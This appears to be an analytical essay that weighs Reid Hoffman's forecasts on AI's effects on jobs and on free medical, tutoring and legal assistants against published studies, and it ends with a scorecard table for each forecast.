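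The study can't prove that AI was the cause. Comparing workers within a firm removes shocks that hit the whole firm, such as a bad year for sales, but a shock to one kind of work, such as the end of the software hiring boom, could still distort the result. The economists found much the same pattern when they excluded technology firms, which makes that explanation less likely. The timing is also odd, because employment of young software developers peaked in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, and few companies could have reorganized around it that quickly. Part of the 16% relative fall can come from growth elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that 16% of young workers lost their jobs.

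Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change in earnings or hours of more than 1%.

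This design links each worker's actual use of AI to their pay, which the Stanford economists could not do. But the surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much. They also sampled people who had jobs, so the results for individual workers don't show what happened to graduates who weren't hired. Both studies could be right if employers are keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners.

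The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

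They name AI only as a possible cause, and a comparison with a trend can't show what caused the gap. But the comparison does raise a difficulty for Hoffman's explanation. If companies hired too many people during the pandemic, white-collar employment should have fallen back to its old path, but it is now 1.5 million below that path. The uncertainty about trade and wars that Hoffman also blames could account for the shortfall, and so could AI, or the old trend may have been about to flatten anyway.

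The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI is much smaller. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. Some may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, which Hoffman and el Kaliouby call "AI washing". Others cut jobs because of AI without mentioning it, and the count excludes posts like the ones Shih took down.

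Lichtenberg reports that the bank also put AI's net effect on employment at a loss of about 16,000 jobs a month in April 2026 and 11,000 in June, with young workers bearing more than their share. Even at the higher rate, a year's losses would be little more than 0.1% of American jobs. Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, which fits Hoffman's prediction that new technology would create new jobs. However, a laid-off graphic designer probably can't move quickly into wiring data centers.

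For now, the economy-wide figures are closer to Hoffman's forecast than to Amodei's. But Hoffman is more confident than the evidence warrants that AI is not the main cause of the decline in entry-level work.

### From misplaced blame to the dual mandate

In April 2026 Hoffman was still mostly defending AI against its critics. "Just about everything is going to be blamed on AI," he said in an interview reported in Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026). He attributed graduates' difficulties to "global turbulence", including tariffs and military conflicts. He said that rising electricity costs had "no correlation with the data centers", and warned countries against becoming the Poland of the new industrial revolution when they could be its England.

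In September, Hoffman opened "AI for All Americans" with people who work hard and still struggle to pay for gas, electricity and doctors. He said they were right to demand that AI serve their needs. He wrote that accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, offer displaced workers only eventual abundance and "rarely volunteer to open their own checkbook". This complaint is fair, and it also applies to the argument that technology has always created new jobs in the end, because that argument doesn't help a worker who loses her job in 2027.

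He also changed his mind about electricity. He called Senator Bernie Sanders's opposition to American data centers "stupid thinking" in *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, a Masters of Scale podcast episode from the Davos conference. He now criticizes accelerationists for denying that data centers raise power bills, and cites a 20% increase in places like New Jersey. He still opposes moratoriums, but now writes that towns are right to reject a project that demands a 30-year tax break and leaves residents paying for the power lines.

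Hoffman's goal is a dual mandate of broad prosperity and American leadership in AI, and he calls the next 36 months crucial to it. He is more specific about data centers. He argues that local governments should use all their leverage to negotiate the terms in public, and that the community should decide whether a project goes ahead. That could bring a town tax revenue and some jobs, but it would help an accounts clerk in another state much less.

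He also wants people to receive direct benefits without waiting a generation. In an interview with the Washington Post that month, he proposed free AI assistants and more AI in public services, according to a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *美媒：领英联合创始人呼吁向怀疑者展示人工智能的好处* (2026). These could save a family money but would not replace a salary.

Hoffman had come closer to addressing income in June, when el Kaliouby asked him about a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund like Norway's. He liked the idea and tied it to the disruption of jobs. He suggested that the government could buy shares in AI companies at the latest market price, preferably with the companies' consent. He thought simply taking a percentage of them would be "very alarming". But a fund that pays full price needs money up front, and its returns come later. He did not say whether displaced workers would receive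 any of those returns.

Policy researchers were asking for more than this. In June 2026, Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* described the many American proposals on AI and work as "a soup, not a plan", and set out a framework that includes "brakes" to give workers more time. Equitable Growth, another Washington think tank, argued in November in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Hoffman had also called for retraining and safety nets in 2023, but to turn that into a policy, he would have to say how much a displaced worker should get, for how long, and who should pay.

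## Medical, tutoring and legal assistants for everyone

Hoffman expects people to gain as patients, students and clients, whatever happens to their jobs. He often predicts both that every doctor, teacher and lawyer will have an AI copilot and that everyone else will have an assistant that provides the same help as these professionals. Only the assistants for the public could take work away from these professions. Doctors with copilots still treat their patients, but someone with a good medical assistant on her phone might skip the appointment.

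Hoffman doesn't expect AI assistants to replace doctors, teachers or lawyers. In January 2025, he argued that a medical assistant on every smartphone is "not putting GPs [general practitioners] out of work", because many people have no GP, or none they can reach at 11 p.m. on a Friday. In an October 2023 talk, he hoped that AI would take over rote work and leave teachers more time for individual students, according to the Computer History Museum's *Humanity + AI* (2023). He expects demand for lawyers to rise.

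Hoffman's argument about GPs works for people without a doctor, since no GP loses a patient when they ask an AI instead. But people who have a doctor can ask an AI too, and GPs could lose some of those visits. South, in *LinkedIn Co-Founder*, a 2026 article for investors, expects cheap AI to put pressure on the prices of billable hours, hourly tutoring and doctors' visits. The article also quotes the podcaster John Hope Bryant, who once spent six figures on a legal case. He thinks AI could cut such a bill to "5 figures and maybe 4". At those prices, law firms would need many more cases to earn the same revenue.

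### From "imagine" to public policy

In the 2023 talk, Hoffman asked his audience to imagine a medical assistant on every smartphone and a tutor for every age on every subject. He also predicted that within ten years everyone would have a personal AI assistant for many parts of life.

By January 2025 he was more definite. In Marketplace's *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he said he could already see how to put a good medical assistant on every smartphone on the planet, with "no invention required", and that people would not need health insurance to use it. Two days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), he said the assistant would be "better than today's average GP" and cost less than $5 an hour to run. He said that any suffering before it arrives "is all on us" for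 not building it faster. This is a serious argument for speed, provided the assistant does make its users healthier.

His advice to patients is more careful than his forecasts. In PBS's *Reid Hoffman on AI* (2025), he called a round-the-clock medical assistant "essentially doable" but recommended AI as a second opinion rather than a first. He repeated this on Masters of Scale in January 2026, adding that patients should ask another doctor if the AI contradicts theirs. This is sensible, but the people he most wants to help have no doctor, so the AI's opinion is their first and possibly their only one.

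In *AI Is the Tsunami*, an April 30, 2026 episode of the podcast Money And Wealth With John Hope Bryant, Hoffman said that "within a small number of years" everyone would have a medical assistant that is "essentially free to operate". South quotes him as also expecting legal and educational assistants of "substantial quality for free for everyone". Sputnik reports that in September he proposed that government and industry together provide free assistants for medical, educational and legal problems.

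### Medicine

The best evidence for Hoffman's medical forecast comes from Microsoft, where he still sits on the board. On October 22, 2026, the company published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question the patient, order tests, debate possible diagnoses and weigh the cost of each test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%.

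The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that doctors without references solved 22% of the 304 hard cases. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its improvement came from better underlying models. This supports Hoffman's argument, because the public can use such models without Microsoft's panel.

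Critics objected that Microsoft left out specialists, who would normally handle cases this hard. But generalists are the right comparison for Hoffman's claim, since he promised something better than the average GP. The emergency cases are also more relevant to that claim than the rare diseases.

The bigger problem is that the patients were simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what happens to patients. In the version Microsoft described in 2025, a language model held the case file and released findings when the doctor or the AI asked for them. Real patients forget things and often don't know which symptoms matter. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

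In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a study led from Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people ask language models medical questions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to decide what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they normally would, which was usually a search engine.

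When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without a chatbot.

Much of the knowledge got lost in conversation because users left out important details and the models mixed good and bad suggestions, which users couldn't tell apart. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

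These models were from 2024, and today's may be much better at asking follow-up questions. But more medical knowledge alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the models could already name the condition about 95% of the time.

An assistant for clinicians avoids part of this difficulty because the clinician describing the case knows what to look for. The first AI assistant at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, commented on a patient's visit only when the clinician asked it to. The version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) used GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes automatically and interrupted only when it detected a serious problem. Penda and OpenAI compared visits to clinicians with and without this assistant, 39,849 in total, at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13%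 fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the study did not show that the assistant improved their health.

Hoffman said on Masters of Scale that it is "almost malpractice" for doctors not to check their work with AI. One study of one clinic network is not enough to support that claim, but the evidence for using AI to check doctors' work is better than the evidence for replacing a doctor's visit with an AI assistant on a phone.

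### Tutoring

AI tutoring has produced both large gains and clear harm. Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard reported the gains in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). In the fall of 2023, 194 physics students studied one topic at home with a GPT-4 tutor and another in a class where they solved problems together with an instructor's help. Half began with the tutor and half with the class. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the AI tutor, and students typically spent 49 minutes on it, compared with 60 in class. They took the test right after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered later.

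*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, found the harm in a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, also in the fall of 2023. Some students practiced mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, others with a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer, and a third group with only their books and notes. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving version by 127%.

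The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as students who had never had it. Many users of the ordinary version had just asked the AI for the answer, and its answers were wrong about half the time.

The main difference in design is how much of the thinking is left to the student. The Harvard tutor took students through a problem one step at a time and did not give away the whole solution. Teachers also wrote correct solutions in advance for both the Harvard tutor and the Turkish hint-giving tutor, which reduced the tutors' mistakes. The Harvard tutor improved test results, whereas the Turkish one only avoided harm. A likely reason is that the Harvard tutor taught a complete, carefully planned lesson, while the Turkish one helped with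 exercises after a teacher had explained the material. Harvard students may also be unusually willing to work through a hint.

Neither trial tested "a tutor on every subject for every age". Teachers had prepared the successful tutors for particular lessons, and a 14-year-old with a free chatbot at home has something closer to the version that lowered exam results. On Conversations with Tyler in 2023, Hoffman suggested a good way to avoid this. A teacher could hand out ten ChatGPT essays, tell students that each deserves a D plus, and ask them to use AI to write something better. The students would still have to work out what makes an essay good.

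In a later British trial, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi had human tutors check every message that an AI tutor drafted for 165 secondary school students. The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with almost no changes. Students with the supervised AI solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students with human tutors alone. The trial kept human tutors involved, as Hoffman would hope. But if tutors can approve three in four messages almost unchanged, each can probably look after more students, and schools may hire fewer tutors.

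### Legal help

Even a mediocre assistant might do the most good in law, because many people now get no legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get no help, or too little, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Hoffman suggests giving ChatGPT or Claude a lease or contract and asking whether it contains anything to worry about, which is good advice for a tenant who would otherwise sign without reading.

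It is harder to say how often the answer will be wrong. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested professional legal research tools in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Tools from the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on about 17% and 33% of questions respectively, and GPT-4 by itself on 43%. AI has improved since. In the October 2025 *Vals Legal AI Report*, ChatGPT and three legal AI products scored between 74% and 78% on research questions, while lawyers scored 69%.

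But law firms supplied those questions, and they know what to ask. A tenant may not know that the date on a court notice matters more than her landlord's insults. In some American states, she has only a few days to answer an eviction suit. If she doesn't mention the notice, an accurate answer about the insults won't help her keep her home.

People also find it hard to judge legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Eike Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 non-lawyers. Participants who didn't know the source of the advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's, though this doesn't show that ChatGPT's advice was right.

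Alaska's court system struggled to build a reliable assistant. NBC News reported in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot* (2026) that a chatbot to help people settle a relative's estate was meant to take three months but took more than a year. During testing, it suggested looking for help among the alumni of a law school in Alaska, but the state has no law school. None of this proves that people are better off without AI. A fair test would compare tenants who have a chatbot with tenants who have nobody to help them, and measure how many keep their homes.

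### A sick child at 11 p.m.

Hoffman's example is a parent worried about a child at 11 p.m. Suppose the child has a fever. The assistant first has to ask the child's age, because a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C (100.4°F) needs medical attention that night. It also has to ask about breathing, drinking, rashes and whether the child is hard to wake, even if the parent has mentioned only the fever.

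Then the parent asks how much acetaminophen to give. A usual dose is 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and 22 pounds is 10 kilograms, so the child should get 100 to 150 milligrams. If the assistant takes "22" to mean kilograms, it will recommend more than twice as much. It also has to find out how strong the medicine in the house is and whether the other parent has already given a dose.

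The most important decision is whether to go to the hospital. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's health assistant on 60 cases written by doctors. It recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Its advice could also become less urgent when the description mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, as a parent might by typing "my husband thinks it's just a cold."

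More caution also has drawbacks. Suppose 1,000 parents ask an assistant about a sick child one night, and 20 of the children need emergency care. An assistant that misses half of these leaves ten very sick children at home. One that catches all 20 but also sends in a fifth of the other 980 creates 196 unnecessary visits, perhaps to an emergency room that is already full. The assistant should be judged by whether it does better than the parents would have done with a search engine or a nurse's telephone line.

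Even a perfect assistant can't listen to the child's lungs, measure blood oxygen or give fluids through a vein. It can help parents decide whether the child needs a clinician, which is very useful at 11 p.m., but if so, a clinician still has to be there to treat the child. Hoffman recognizes this when he imagines an assistant telling a patient to go to the emergency room at once.

When a doctor uses an AI copilot and the advice is wrong, the patient can sue the doctor. Hoffman offered a rule for AI makers' liability in 2023, when Tyler Cowen asked him about a user who builds a bomb with a chatbot's help. He wanted a set of safety tests, with the maker responsible for failures "within the test set" and the individual responsible for everything else. He also said that developers should be liable wherever they can protect people much better than people can protect themselves.

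These principles conflict if the child has a rare illness that the tests do not cover, because the first holds the parent responsible and the second holds the developer responsible. The second seems fairer here, since the parent cannot test a medical assistant before relying on it. The first would also reward a company for keeping its test set small, unless a regulator wrote the tests.

American law has not settled the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenage user. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have forbidden people to use its models for tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional involved. This rule may protect OpenAI in court, but it does little for the parent at 11 p.m., who asked because no professional was available. The Federal Trade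 Commission required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether it performed as well as a human one.

### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

Availability is no longer the main obstacle. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, and the chatbot has a free version. A public program like the one Hoffman proposes would therefore add little if it only paid for access. It could do more by testing the assistants with ordinary users, connecting them to nurses, teachers and legal aid offices, and deciding in advance who compensates people for bad advice.

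In the table, a forecast counts as met only if people can get the assistant and good evidence shows that it helps. The deadlines for several of these forecasts are still years away.

| Forecast | Available? | Proven benefit? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copilot for most professionals (Hoffman, 2023) | Yes | Yes in some jobs, including fewer errors by clinicians in Nairobi | Met |
| A personal AI assistant for everyone by 2033 (Computer History Museum, 2023) | To anyone with a phone and a connection | Depends on the use | Partly met |
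| A good medical assistant that needs "no invention" (Marketplace, January 2025) | Yes | Not for the public; people with 2024 models did no better than people without them | Partly met |
| A tutor on every subject for every age (Marketplace, January 2025) | Yes | Only for carefully prepared lessons; unguarded help can do harm | Partly met |
| Better than the average GP for under $5 an hour (Council on Foreign Relations, January 2025) | Yes, at that price | On simulated cases only | Partly met |
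| An essentially free medical assistant for all (South, April 2026) | Free versions exist, but not everyone can use them | Not yet | Partly met |
| Free legal help of "substantial quality" (South, April 2026) | Free chatbots will read a lease | No good evidence that people get better legal results | Partly met |
| Free assistants as public policy (Sputnik, September 2026) | Still a proposal | Nothing to test | Not yet met |
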